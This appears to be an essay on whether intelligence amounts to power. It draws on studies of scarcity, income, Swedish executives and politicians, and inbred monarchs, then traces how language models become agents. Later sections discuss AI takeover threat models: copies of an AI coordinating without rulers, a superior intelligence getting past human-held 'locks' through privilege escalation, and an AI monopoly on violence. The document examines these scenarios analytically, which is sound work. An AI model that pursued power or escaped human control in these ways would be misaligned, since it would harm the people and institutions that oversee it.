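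The payday study differs from the harvest study because payday comes every few weeks and the harvest once a year, and a worry that lasts for months may do more damage. In Zambia, though, Dietmar Fehr, Günther Fink and Kelsey Jack found that farmers made some choices more consistently when money was scarce. People tend to hold on to what they own, even when offered something equally good, and this bias was weaker among farmers who were short of money. Scarcity may focus attention on some decisions while taking it away from others.

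Supreet Kaur, Sendhil Mullainathan and their colleagues found a more favourable result among Indian workers who were paid by the piece to make disposable plates from leaves. Workers who received part of their wages early quickly paid off debts, then produced about 7% more and made fewer careless mistakes. Mullainathan also worked on the original study, but this experiment measured real work and randomised the timing of the payments. In 2021, Michael O'Donnell and colleagues repeated 20 experiments from the wider literature on scarcity. Some clearly replicated and others clearly failed to, so that literature as a whole is inconclusive.

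Money worries therefore probably do distract some people, especially when they are severe, but a general loss of 10 or 13 IQ points looks too high. A farmer who solves one more problem after being paid has probably regained the use of an ability he already had, as people do after a good night's sleep.

Resources and intelligence would still be distinct even if the effect were large. Two farmers with equal scores after the harvest might have very different amounts of money, and the richer one could still buy more land. But researchers who want to hold intelligence fixed while giving out money would have to measure it before and after.

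### Test scores, income and wealth

People who do well on intelligence tests earn more on average, but the relationship is fairly loose. Tarmo Strenze combined many long-term studies in 2007 and found a correlation of about 0.23 between test scores in youth and later income. If test scores and the logarithm of income both follow bell curves, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people will also earn more about 57% of the time. Strenze also found that parents' social position predicted success nearly as well as test scores did.

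IQ is even less closely related to wealth than to income. Jay Zagorsky studied 7,403 Americans in their forties and found a correlation of 0.30 between IQ and income but only 0.16 between IQ and net worth. After he adjusted for education and other differences between people, each extra IQ point still went with $234 to $616 more income a year, but he couldn't detect any relationship with wealth. This may be because some clever people spend their good salaries, while other people inherit a house.

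Sala and Gobet, in *Are rich people more intelligent*, give another argument that luck matters. Intelligence scores follow a bell curve, but a small minority of people own most of the wealth. They conclude that intelligence alone can't explain the gap between rich and poor. The conclusion is surely right, but the difference between the two distributions doesn't prove it, because small differences in skill can produce large differences in wealth when gains compound. Someone who earns 7% a year on her savings for 40 years ends up with more than twice as much as someone who starts with the same amount and earns 5%. The weak correlations are better evidence, and so are lottery winners, who got rich without any change in ability.

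Among the highest earners, those who earn more may not score any higher on intelligence tests. Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) compared the earnings of 59,387 Swedish men with their test scores from conscription. Scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at around one standard deviation above average, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

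If the correlation between scores and earnings were 0.4, the top 1% would average about 116, so an average of 115 isn't strange in itself. The next 1% would average about 113, only three points lower, even without a plateau. The army's test sorted men into nine bands, each about seven points wide, which makes such a small difference harder to see. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö repeated the analysis in Norway and Finland and found that average scores there kept rising among the top earners. The plateau may be peculiar to Sweden or to the Swedish data.

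If scores do level off, luck is one explanation. Sala and Gobet mention another, which is that many very intelligent people choose the work that interests them most over the work that pays best. A mathematician who turns down a job at a bank earns less but may be getting exactly what she wants. Income is therefore a poor measure of how well people achieve their goals, and of how intelligent they are.

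### The same money in different hands

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that we should judge people's advantages by what they are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities, rather than by their income. A wealthy person who fasts may eat as little as a famine victim, but the wealthy person could choose to eat. Sen also pointed out that people differ in how much they can do with the same money, for reasons economists call conversion factors.

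Suppose a bus ride to town costs $2, but the bus has no ramp, so a woman who uses a wheelchair has to pay $10 for a taxi. With $40 a week for travel, her neighbour can make 20 trips by bus and she can make four by taxi. An extra $20 gives the neighbour ten more trips and gives her two. Her disadvantage grows with the budget because the conversion factor multiplies the money. If disability subtracted a fixed number of trips, both women would gain the same number of trips from the extra $20. If no taxi could carry a wheelchair, she would make no trips, however much money she had.

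Sen listed several sources of such differences. Some are personal, such as illness, age or disability. Others include the climate, local crime and public services, what a society expects people to own before they can appear in public without shame, and how a family shares its income. The effect of disability can be large. Wiebke Kuklys estimated that 23% of people in British families with a disabled member were below the poverty line, compared with 18% of the whole population. When she counted the extra income these families needed to reach the same standard of living, the figure for them rose to 47%.

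Intelligence can be a conversion factor too. The traveller with two train tickets gained nothing from the second ticket unless she could tell which town was better. Suresh de Mel, David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff gave grants of about $100 or $200 to randomly chosen owners of tiny businesses in Sri Lanka. The average real return was around 5% a month, but owners with more schooling, or a better memory for strings of digits, earned more from the same grant.

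Women's businesses in the Sri Lankan trial gained almost nothing on average. Later work by Arielle Bernhardt and colleagues suggested that much of the women's capital had gone into their husbands' businesses. Where a woman ran the only business in the household, her profits rose about as much as a man's. The way a family shares money, one of the factors on Sen's list, could therefore explain a result that at first looked like a difference in ability or ambition.

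Multiplication is only an approximation, however. The Kenyan lump sums show that money may achieve very little until there is enough to buy a motorbike or stock a shop. Money can also replace an ability instead of making it more valuable. Reading maps well is a big advantage for a visitor who has to walk around a strange city, but it makes hardly any difference once the visitor can afford taxis.

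## Rulers, politicians and executives

Money lets a person hire help, but a ruler can get far more help by giving orders. This is why Stalin is a problem for defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In May 2026, Patel described a conversation in which he had defined intelligence this way, and the other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel thinks these men are clever, but he doesn't think a superintelligence would be a more extreme version of Trump.

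Patel argues that power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to work together, and much less from brilliant scheming. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and it gives its president a lot of authority. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy are misleading because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He adds that extreme power may be even less related to intelligence than to height, and that intelligence does more for a whole society than for the individuals who have it.

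### What an office adds

At noon on 20 January 2025, Joe Biden lost the right to command the US armed forces and Donald Trump gained it. Like Ana and Ben's exchange of wallets, a handover of office changes what two people can do without changing their intelligence or other abilities.

An office multiplies the effect of its holder's decisions. Suppose a president gives an instruction to ten officials, each of them passes it on to ten more, and so on. After five steps it reaches 100,000 people. If each of them spends a 40-hour week carrying it out, an hour of the president's thinking directs four million hours of work. How well those hours are used depends on how wise the instruction is. Some of its meaning also gets lost. If each step preserves 90% of what the president intended, 59% is left after five.

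People obey rulers for reasons including pay, habit, fear and a belief that the ruler has a right to command. Fear alone can't be enough, because no ruler can personally punish 100,000 people. He needs police, and they have to obey him too. Each official's obedience therefore depends partly on what he expects the others to do.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a simple model of this kind of situation in 1978. Suppose that, out of 100 officials, one will disobey on his own, another will disobey once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on. The first refusal then sets off all the others. But if the second official waits for two people instead of one, the first refuses alone and the other 99 go on obeying. This small difference in one official's caution decides whether the ruler keeps power, however intelligent the ruler is.

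Real governments can collapse almost as suddenly. Nicolae Ceaușescu had led Romania for 24 years when a crowd in Bucharest booed his speech on 21 December 1989. The army changed sides the next day, and soldiers shot him on 25 December.

Getting an office may take more ability than keeping it. Stalin, a cobbler's son, became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, when the post was mainly administrative. He used it to put his supporters in important jobs, which took political skill that his rivals underestimated. By June 1941 his position was so strong that he could dismiss repeated warnings of a German invasion, be disastrously wrong, and stay in power. This was a serious failure of intelligence in the sense of learning, but it would hardly affect a measure based on how far he got his way over his whole career.

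### Three kinds of power

Giving orders is only one way of getting things done. John Wentworth's *Three Notions of “Power”* distinguishes between dominance, bargaining power and the ability to get what one wants when nobody can supply it.

Dominance means that other people back down. Wentworth's example is Zhu Di, the emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, who stood at the top of a hierarchy covering a vast territory. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, but he often sent them home with gifts worth more than theirs. Wentworth takes this as a sign that dominance didn't give the emperor much bargaining power. Alternatively, the emperor may have valued the show of submission and considered the gifts a reasonable exchange for it.

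Bargaining power is the ability to get things in trade, which in practice mostly means money. Kevin Systrom co-founded Instagram, which Facebook bought for $1 billion in 2012. He presumably became very rich, but the company had only 13 employees, so he had few people to command. A commenter pointed out that dominance rests on credible threats, and that it can turn into bargaining power and vice versa. For example, a robber can use a gun to get money, and someone with money can buy a gun.

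For the third kind, Wentworth describes Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer who deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox, a milder disease, during a smallpox outbreak in 1774. He did so because he knew that milkmaids who had caught cowpox didn't get smallpox. Edward Jenner made the method famous some 20 years later. Louis XV of France died of smallpox the year of Jesty's experiment, despite his wealth and authority.

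The comparison is a little unfair to the king's doctors, who could have inoculated him with material from smallpox sores. This older method was riskier than using cowpox, but the king's successor was inoculated this way a few weeks after the king died. Wentworth's general point still holds. Orders and money can only obtain what somebody already knows how to provide, and a buyer who doesn't understand the problem can't easily tell a real cure from a fake one. Jesty noticed a pattern and applied it to a new case, which is intelligence in the learning sense. It protected his family but didn't give him power over anyone else.

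*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* makes a similar distinction using ideas from computer security. Much of a powerful person's position is "keyholder" power, meaning that many locks in the world open for that person. A bank responds to a billionaire's signature, and an army responds to a president's order. The key often contains nothing to understand. A random password of ten letters and digits has about 60 bits and no pattern, so even Solomonoff's predictor couldn't guess it efficiently. An intelligent thief would look for another way in, perhaps persuading a clerk to reset the password. Security engineers call this privilege escalation, which means gaining access that the system's designers didn't mean to give.

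According to the essay, intelligence can increase a person's power, but existing power usually increases it more, because assets make it easier to acquire more assets. The essay expresses doubt that anyone in recorded history has gained power both drastically and rapidly through intelligence alone. Stalin's rise took years, and he relied throughout on an organisation that other people had built.

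### The scores of Swedish politicians and executives

Researchers can compare intelligence with power unusually well in Sweden, because for decades the army gave its conscription tests to nearly every man at about 18. The cognitive test included reasoning, vocabulary and spatial problems. A psychologist also interviewed conscripts and rated their character. The tests came before most careers began, so holding a powerful job can't have raised the scores.

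*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked these scores to candidates in Swedish elections from 1982 to 2010. On the cognitive test, mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man (equivalent to an IQ of about 110), and members of parliament scored 0.84 above (about 113). Candidates who failed to win a council seat were much closer to average. Mayors had the same scores as chief executives of companies with 25 to 250 employees but earned substantially less. Medical doctors had higher cognitive scores than any group of politicians or executives.

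Rich families might get their children into both good schools and political office, so Dal Bó and colleagues also compared politicians with their siblings. The gap in cognitive scores between elected politicians and their siblings was 70% as large as the gap between elected politicians and the whole population, so family background explains less than half of the difference. The fathers of local councillors also had incomes much like those of other men.

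However, more powerful politicians don't always score higher. Dal Bó and colleagues write that Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, because municipalities run schools and elderly care and spend about a quarter of the country's GDP. Yet members of parliament score slightly higher than mayors.

In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) studied 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010. They counted companies with assets of more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) as large.

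| Trait at 18 | Share of men scoring below the median large-company executive | Weight in predicting who becomes a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Character (the psychologist's rating) | 92% | 58% |
| Cognitive ability | 83% | 31% |
| Height | 74% | 12% |

The army's psychologists gave higher ratings to conscripts who showed persistence, emotional stability, independence, initiative and a willingness to take responsibility. The rating therefore partly measures agency, and it is a better predictor than the cognitive test of who will run a company.

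Patel's remark about height doesn't hold for these executives. The median large-company executive is about 14 IQ points above average but only about 4 centimetres taller than average. Adams and colleagues calculate that an extra centimetre of height helps a man's chances of becoming a chief executive about as much as 0.9 IQ points. *Are tall men more likely to be leaders because of height bias* (2010) quotes a Swedish working paper which found that men 10 centimetres taller are 2.2 percentage points more likely to be managers. At least half of the link between height and leadership arises because taller men also tend to have higher cognitive and character scores.

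Patel is right that the most powerful people are not usually the cleverest. Fewer than one in five of the large-company executives were in the top 5% for cognitive ability. There were roughly 140 of them, or one man in 9,000, so if cognitive scores alone decided who got the jobs, the executives would all have IQs above about 155. Their median is around 114. This implies a correlation of about 0.24 between cognitive scores and whatever decides who gets the job, assuming both are normally distributed. That is almost the same as the correlation between test scores and income.

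One of the main replies to Patel is that intelligence can matter a great deal even if the correlation is weak. On the same assumptions, a man with an IQ of 130 is six or seven times as likely as an average man to head a large company, and over 50 times as likely as a man with an IQ of 70. So intelligence can be one of several strong influences on who becomes powerful, even though most intelligent people never do.

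Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the smartest people may not find the pressure and uncertainty of an executive's job worth the money. But this can't fully explain why more of them aren't executives. For every large-company executive, more than 100 men in lower-level management had a better combination of the three traits than the median executive. Presumably many of these men would have accepted a promotion.

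The three traits explain even less of executives' high pay. Large-company executives earned about 12 times as much as the average man outside the high-skill professions. When Adams and colleagues took the traits into account, the ratio fell only to 9.7. Most of the extra pay must come from other things, such as experience, connections, luck and the size of the company.

Neither study includes anyone with power like Stalin's. Swedish parties choose their candidates in a stable democracy, and a system that chooses leaders by violence or loyalty might select for quite different traits.

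### Kings who inherited the job

Voters and company boards choose people partly for their ability, so it is hard to separate the effect of the office from the effect of the person. Hereditary monarchs got the office regardless of ability. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) uses this to estimate how much a ruler's ability benefited the state.

The study covered 13 European states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. It used ratings by Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who graded monarchs' intellects in the early twentieth century from historians' accounts. Woods rated the ruler clearly capable in 123 of the 339 reigns, clearly incapable in 128 and neither in 88. Able rulers had more successful states, but this could be because historians judge a king clever when his wars go well.

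To get around this problem, Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding, which tends to reduce cognitive ability. The coefficient of inbreeding is the chance that both of a person's copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for the child of first cousins, 12.5% for the child of an uncle and niece, and 25% for the child of a brother and sister. Royal families married relatives for centuries without knowing it was harmful.

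Carlos II of Spain had an inbreeding coefficient of 25.36%, slightly higher than that of a child of two siblings. His parents were uncle and niece, which accounts for 12.5 points, and the rest comes from earlier marriages between relatives. He didn't talk until he was four or walk until he was eight. As king, he could neither govern nor choose competent ministers, and Spain declined. Carlos III, who became king in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9%. Woods described him as not brilliant but well balanced. He chose capable ministers, and finances and trade improved under them.

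Across all the rulers with known family trees, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. An increase of one standard deviation in inbreeding lowered a ruler's ability grade by 0.29 standard deviations.
2. The same increase in inbreeding reduced the state's territory by 4.7% over a reign.
3. If inbreeding affected territory only through ability, one standard deviation of ability was worth 4.7 ÷ 0.29, or about 16% more territory.

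The corresponding figure for the number of people living in the state's towns was 14%. The second step only compares family trees with maps, so it doesn't depend on any historian's opinion.

The third step depends on a stronger assumption. Kings of struggling states might have married relatives for political reasons, and their sons would then have been inbred and also inherited the state's problems. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeated the analysis using only the inbreeding that came from earlier generations, not from the parents' own close relationship, and got similar results. Inbreeding might also affect state performance through temperament or health. In an exploratory analysis, they estimate that about three quarters of the effect came through cognitive ability, and they found no sign that physical traits such as height or strength played a part.

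The harm was concentrated among the most inbred 30% of rulers, so the study is stronger evidence that an incapable king could ruin a country than that a brilliant king did much better than a competent one. But ability seems to have improved some difficult decisions, since capable rulers fought fewer foreign wars and won more of their battles.

The effect almost disappeared where parliaments or other institutions put substantial limits on the ruler. In England, for example, rulers' ability was strongly related to the state's performance before 1600, as in France and Spain, but not afterwards, when the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution strengthened parliament. The paper's abstract suggests that parliaments may have shielded northern European states from the effects of inbreeding, which was especially common among their dynasties.

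This fits the idea that ability and authority multiply each other's effects. A king who could command an army without asking anyone could do a great deal of good or harm with it, so his judgement mattered more than that of a king who needed parliament's consent. Ability may still have mattered under parliaments, with decisions depending on the abilities of ministers and members of parliament instead of the king's.

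Authority therefore explains why an incapable man could be powerful, as Patel argues, but it also makes ability more important. Ottinger and Voigtländer cite modern evidence consistent with this. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found that economic growth tends to change after a leader dies in office of natural causes or in an accident, particularly when the leader was an autocrat.

### Clever people and clever countries

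Patel also claims that intelligence benefits societies more than individuals. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty and was buried in an unmarked grave. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and Patel thinks they helped it build an empire.

He draws on the economist Garett Jones, who argued in *Hive Mind* (2015) that one extra IQ point is associated with about 1% higher pay within a country but about 6% higher income per person between countries. A ten-point gap would then be associated with roughly 10% higher pay within a country and nearly 80% higher income per person between countries. Jones's explanations include saving, cooperation, voting and teamwork.

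To illustrate the argument about teams, suppose a machine has ten parts, each made by a different worker, and works only if all ten are sound. If each worker gets their part right 90% of the time, 35% of the machines work. Replacing one worker with someone who gets it right 95% of the time raises the share only to 37%, while replacing all ten raises it to 60%. A careful worker adds much more when the other workers are careful too, and everyone who uses the machines benefits.

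Critics have challenged both the national scores and what Jones infers from them. Many of the scores come from collections by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who sometimes relied on small or unrepresentative samples. They put the average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa below 70. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and two colleagues reviewed the African studies more systematically and got about 82. They also questioned whether Western tests measure the same thing in Africa. An error of more than ten points for a whole region is large compared with the differences Jones wants to explain.

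It is also uncertain whether higher test scores make countries richer, because richer countries can afford better food, medicine and schools, all of which can raise scores. Average IQ scores in many industrial countries rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. Political institutions can also have a very large effect on a country's wealth. North and South Korea were one country until 1945, but by most estimates the South's income per person is now more than 20 times the North's. No plausible difference in intelligence at the time of the division could explain this gap.

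The 6% figure is therefore weak evidence for what an extra IQ point would do for a country. Patel's broader point, that the benefits of intelligence often go to other people, doesn't depend on that figure. Inventors usually capture only part of the value of their inventions, and Trevithick captured very little.

### Whether the same holds between species, or for AI

Yudkowsky's *The Power of Intelligence* (2007) argues instead that comparing people with each other greatly understates what intelligence can do. Humans control the planet because of their brains, and people who say intelligence is no match for a gun forget that somebody had to invent guns. Slate Star Codex restates the related argument that the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the immense gap between mice and chimpanzees.

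This warning applies to the Swedish data. Height may be a poor predictor of who scores the most points among professional basketball players, but only because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, we can't use a correlation of 0.24 among Swedish men to predict what would happen if people faced something as far ahead of them in intelligence as they are of chimpanzees.

It is less clear that the human range of intelligence is narrow. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that cognitive performance is hard to measure on one scale. The range looks wide in chess, for example. A program beat a human tournament player in 1967, but it took another 30 years for one to beat the world champion in a match.

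The comparison between species also mixes intelligence with cooperation. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of starvation and exhaustion in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, without knowing how to prepare it safely. They lacked knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over generations. Intelligence was essential, since no chimpanzee could have learned all of this, but an intelligent person starting from nothing would still have struggled to survive.

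An AI might not need human collaborators as much, because it could copy itself. In a reply to Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader imagined thousands of nearly identical copies working towards the same goals. People have to combine one person's scientific understanding with another's ability to lead, and complicated social processes determine who ends up in charge. A single AI might have both abilities, and its copies could cooperate without a president.

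This would remove one reason why brilliant people often have little power, but copies don't supply everything that collaborators do. A thousand copies of Ben would all believe that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so asking them for a second opinion would be useless. Identical minds can also have conflicting interests. If each copy wants a reward for itself, they may compete for it, as two people who both want to be president do. And copies need computers and electricity, which somebody has to provide.

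People also disagree about whether a society of AIs would have rulers. Wentworth thinks dominance is a crude way for animals with limited abilities to avoid fights, and that more capable minds would mostly coordinate by other means, such as markets. He points out that big companies are already delayed by waiting for their top executives' attention. One commenter disagrees, arguing that defence, law and taxes all depend on the ability to compel people, and expects a single AI to end up with a monopoly on violence.

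Copies would also still face many locks that open for particular people. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* suggests that a sufficiently superior intelligence might get past all of these locks, as humans got past the natural order that chimpanzees depended on, but that this may become harder as people put more of the world behind them. The essay also suggests that experience may bias both sides. World leaders know how much depends on holding the right keys, while the independent researchers who worry about AI are often outsiders who rely on their own ability.

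Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than one AI to outthink everybody. Such firms could become powerful without breaking into anything, because customers would pay them and owners would find it profitable to give them access to bank accounts and computers.

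## A language model before and after it becomes an agent

The AI systems that might run such firms begin as text predictors, and developers turn them into agents in stages. One can therefore follow a single kind of system as it changes from something like Solomonoff's predictor into a shopkeeper with a budget.

| Stage | What developers add | What mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Training to predict text | Intelligence |
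| Chat model | Training on instructions and on people's ratings of answers | Goal-directedness, weakly |
| Model trained on long tasks | Rewards for completing them | Goal-directedness, and perhaps some intelligence |
| Deployed agent | Tools, memory, money and permissions | Affordances |

The stages overlap in practice. For example, developers may include questions and answers in the text a base model learns from, and often let models use tools during reinforcement learning.

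### Predicting text

Training a base model lowers its log loss, so its forecasts can be used to make a shorter record, as with the biased coin. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves, roughly, that good next-word predictors are equivalent to good compressors of a particular kind.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models that compress text better also tend to score higher on tests of other abilities, although better compression doesn't guarantee this. The study measured how many bits per character 31 public models needed to encode recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, which they were unlikely to have seen in training. It compared this with their scores on twelve benchmarks, which are standard tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. The correlation between average bits per character and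 average score was −0.93, and a straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of about three percentage points.

Huang and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's goal-achievement definition of intelligence and use benchmark averages as a stand-in for it. But benchmarks, much like IQ tests, consist of set questions with scored answers, so their result is at least as relevant to intelligence in the learning sense. The correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the subject, for example when they used web pages to predict mathematics scores. They left the Qwen models out of the mathematics comparison because Qwen's developers had apparently trained them on some of the test questions.

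*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) later found that a logarithmic curve fitted the relationship about twice as well as a straight line. It tested programming models in several languages and on several kinds of task, and found a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the score. On this curve, equal savings in bits multiply the score by the same factor. If one saving raises the score from 20 to 30, the next raises it from 30 to 45.

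Compression is a less reliable guide to how a model will perform after further training. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) compared models that differed quite a bit in how accurately they predicted text, and found that most of the difference disappeared after training on specific language tasks. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) mentions similar doubts about tasks involving long texts.

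Compression also takes computing power, so *Information Capacity* (2025) rates models by how well they compress text relative to the computing power they use. Models of different sizes in the same series get similar ratings, so this measure seems to avoid the problem with the gardener, whose tomatoes per dollar fell as her budget grew.

A more philosophical doubt is whether compression amounts to understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) contrasts the astronomer Johannes Kepler, whose laws of planetary motion replaced long tables of observations, with a stenographer who copies the same tables in shorthand. Both shorten the record, but only Kepler's laws explain how the planets move and predict where they will be next year. Testing models on new text, as Huang and colleagues did, therefore helps distinguish the two kinds of compression, since a model that had only memorised its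 training data would do badly.

### Whether a predictor of agents is an agent

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a text predictor to a forklift. A weak person with a forklift can lift more than a strong person without one. Similarly, he argues, a text predictor can add intelligence to whoever uses it without having goals of its own. The user may be a person or another AI system, including one that developers build from the same predictor. If most of an agent's intelligence comes from a predictor that others can also use, Barak expects many competing agents instead of one dominant one. He adds that this might not be any safer.

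Unlike a forklift, a text predictor contains a model of people with goals, because it has learned from the writing of millions of them. In 2022, a writer using the name janus argued for the "simulator" view on LessWrong, comparing a base model to a physics engine for text. On this view, the model can produce a saint, a swindler or an argument between them without having the goals that these characters have.

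One objection is that a model can't predict agents well without representing their goals. To predict a chess player's moves, it has to represent that she is trying to win and how good she is. It may even need abilities that the writer of a text didn't need to write it. Yudkowsky has pointed out that scientists who report an experiment only have to copy down the result, but a program that predicts their paper has to work out the result.

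A model can represent a goal, as the objection says, without having it. Suppose a beginner in a certain position makes a losing move 70% of the time and a winning move 30% of the time. A predictor that gives these probabilities has an average loss of 0.88 bits, while one that reverses them has an average loss of 1.37 bits. Training therefore pushes the model to give the losing move the higher probability, however well it represents the player's wish to win.

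But a model that can represent many goals needs very little to start acting on one of them. If a user writes "the following moves are by a grandmaster" at the top of the page, the same network will probably predict better moves. Barak also concedes that GPT, which he says isn't an agent, can play one if someone asks it to.

### From base model to chat model

A base model given a question may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on examples of good answers, then on people's ratings of its own answers.

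This extra training can change a model's behaviour a lot with relatively little computing. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 suggests that turning the base model into a chat model changed its intelligence little. The chat model was far more useful to most people, but it averaged 74.0% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, compared with 73.7% for the base model. It was worse at one part of prediction, which is estimating how likely its answers were to be right. When the base model gave an answer a probability of 80%, it was right about 80% of the time, and the chat model's probabilities were less accurate.

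The programming models tested by Xuyang and colleagues are a more modest example. StarCoder2-3B left 136 answers blank on a benchmark. After further training on fewer than 5,000 examples, it left one blank. The researchers had chosen examples like those the models had already seen, so the training presumably taught the model little more than to give its answers in the right form.

A chat model passes Bengio and colleagues' undemanding test for goal-directedness because it favours helpful answers over unhelpful ones. But like the professor with auto-activation deficit, it has almost no initiative.

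### Training on long tasks

Developers next train the model by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks graded by tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that this training raised one model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%.

It isn't clear how much of such a gain is new intelligence. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University gave base models and trained models many attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved as many or more. Even a model that is right only 5% of the time has a 96% chance of being right at least once in 64 tries. In these cases, training seems mainly to have made the models choose good approaches more consistently. Other researchers have reported that longer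 training produces new abilities, so this may not hold for today's leading models.

If training makes a model choose more consistently, one might expect more intelligent models to pursue goals more coherently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme and its collaborators, tested this by dividing models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

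Kitchen scales that always read 50 grams too high have a bias of 50 and no variance. Scales that read 50 grams too high half the time and 50 grams too low the other half have no bias, but a variance of 2,500. The average squared error is 2,500 in both cases. Hägele and colleagues call the share of this error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first scales score 0 and the second score 1. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would score low, and one that failed in a different way each time would score high.

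They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about how an AI should behave. Unless otherwise noted, each model attempted each question at least 30 times. (For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probabilities the model gave to each answer.)

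Errors were less coherent on questions that took longer to reason through. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably less coherent. Errors were also less coherent in software repairs that took more actions.

Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but tended to make less coherent errors on the hardest questions, though the data were noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

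Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They note that very few of the ways a complex system can behave amount to pursuing one fixed goal, so developers have to train that behaviour into it. But they acknowledge that their tasks had clear correct answers, and they expect bias, or consistent error, to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing.

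The score is also easy to misread because it measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model's error consists of 60 units of bias and 40 of variance, while a larger model's consists of 5 units of bias and 15 of variance. The larger model's incoherence is 75%, compared with 40% for the small one, even though its results vary far less from one attempt to the next. A model can therefore score as more incoherent while pursuing the intended goal more reliably.

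Averaging several attempts can reduce the variance further. In an experiment with o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged. At that rate, averaging ten attempts by the larger model would reduce its variance from 15 units to 1.5, and its incoherence to 23%. An agent often can't average its attempts in the real world, because it can't undo the first one once it has deleted a file or signed a contract.

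Critics on LessWrong object that "coherence" has at least two meanings. It can mean how well the parts of something work together compared with how well they could. By this standard, a company with ten employees and one product may be more coherent than the large company it grows into, and a worm may be more coherent than a person. Coherence can also mean the ability to direct many steps towards one result, which the large company and the person do far better. The critics argue that this ability matters more for the danger from AI, and that AI companies deliberately train for it. A capable agent with some conflicting tendencies could still defeat a simpler and more consistent one.

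This objection is stronger against the paper's general conclusion than against its measurements. It applies most directly to a survey the paper also reports, in which people judged animals, organisations and AI models. Some respondents rated intelligence and others rated coherence, and the entities rated as more intelligent were also rated as less coherent. But someone with ten unrelated hobbies looks incoherent if the test is whether a single goal explains everything he does, even if none of the hobbies interferes with the others.

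### The same model with different equipment

Developers can also change a model's harness without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The harness is the program that passes the model's outputs to the outside world and returns the results. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes tests for AI, reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model can use at one time.

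Managing context matters in a long game because the record of past moves can become too long for the model to consult in full. A model that loses track of a rule it has discovered is much like a person with anterograde amnesia. Both scores are from the same day, so later training doesn't explain the difference.

Players have to work out the rules of these games themselves, so the test measures learning. Whether the better harness made the AI more intelligent therefore depends on what counts as the AI, as with Otto and his notebook. The network was the same, but the network and the harness together learned the games better. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models, which is sensible because it gives every model the same harness.

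The two scores don't show which features of the harness made the difference. In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) propose a way to find out. A sender describes something, such as a chess game, to a receiver that has the same model and tools. The more the receiver can work out for itself, the shorter the message can be. A component's value is how many bits shorter the average message becomes when that component is added.

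| Component | Message without it | Message with it | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that reverses text, for text written backwards | 2.88 per byte | 0.74 per byte | 2.14 |
| List of legal moves in chess | 9.83 per move | 6.55 per move | 3.28 |
| Relevant documents for a question | 24.5 per answer | 6.2 per answer | 18.3 |
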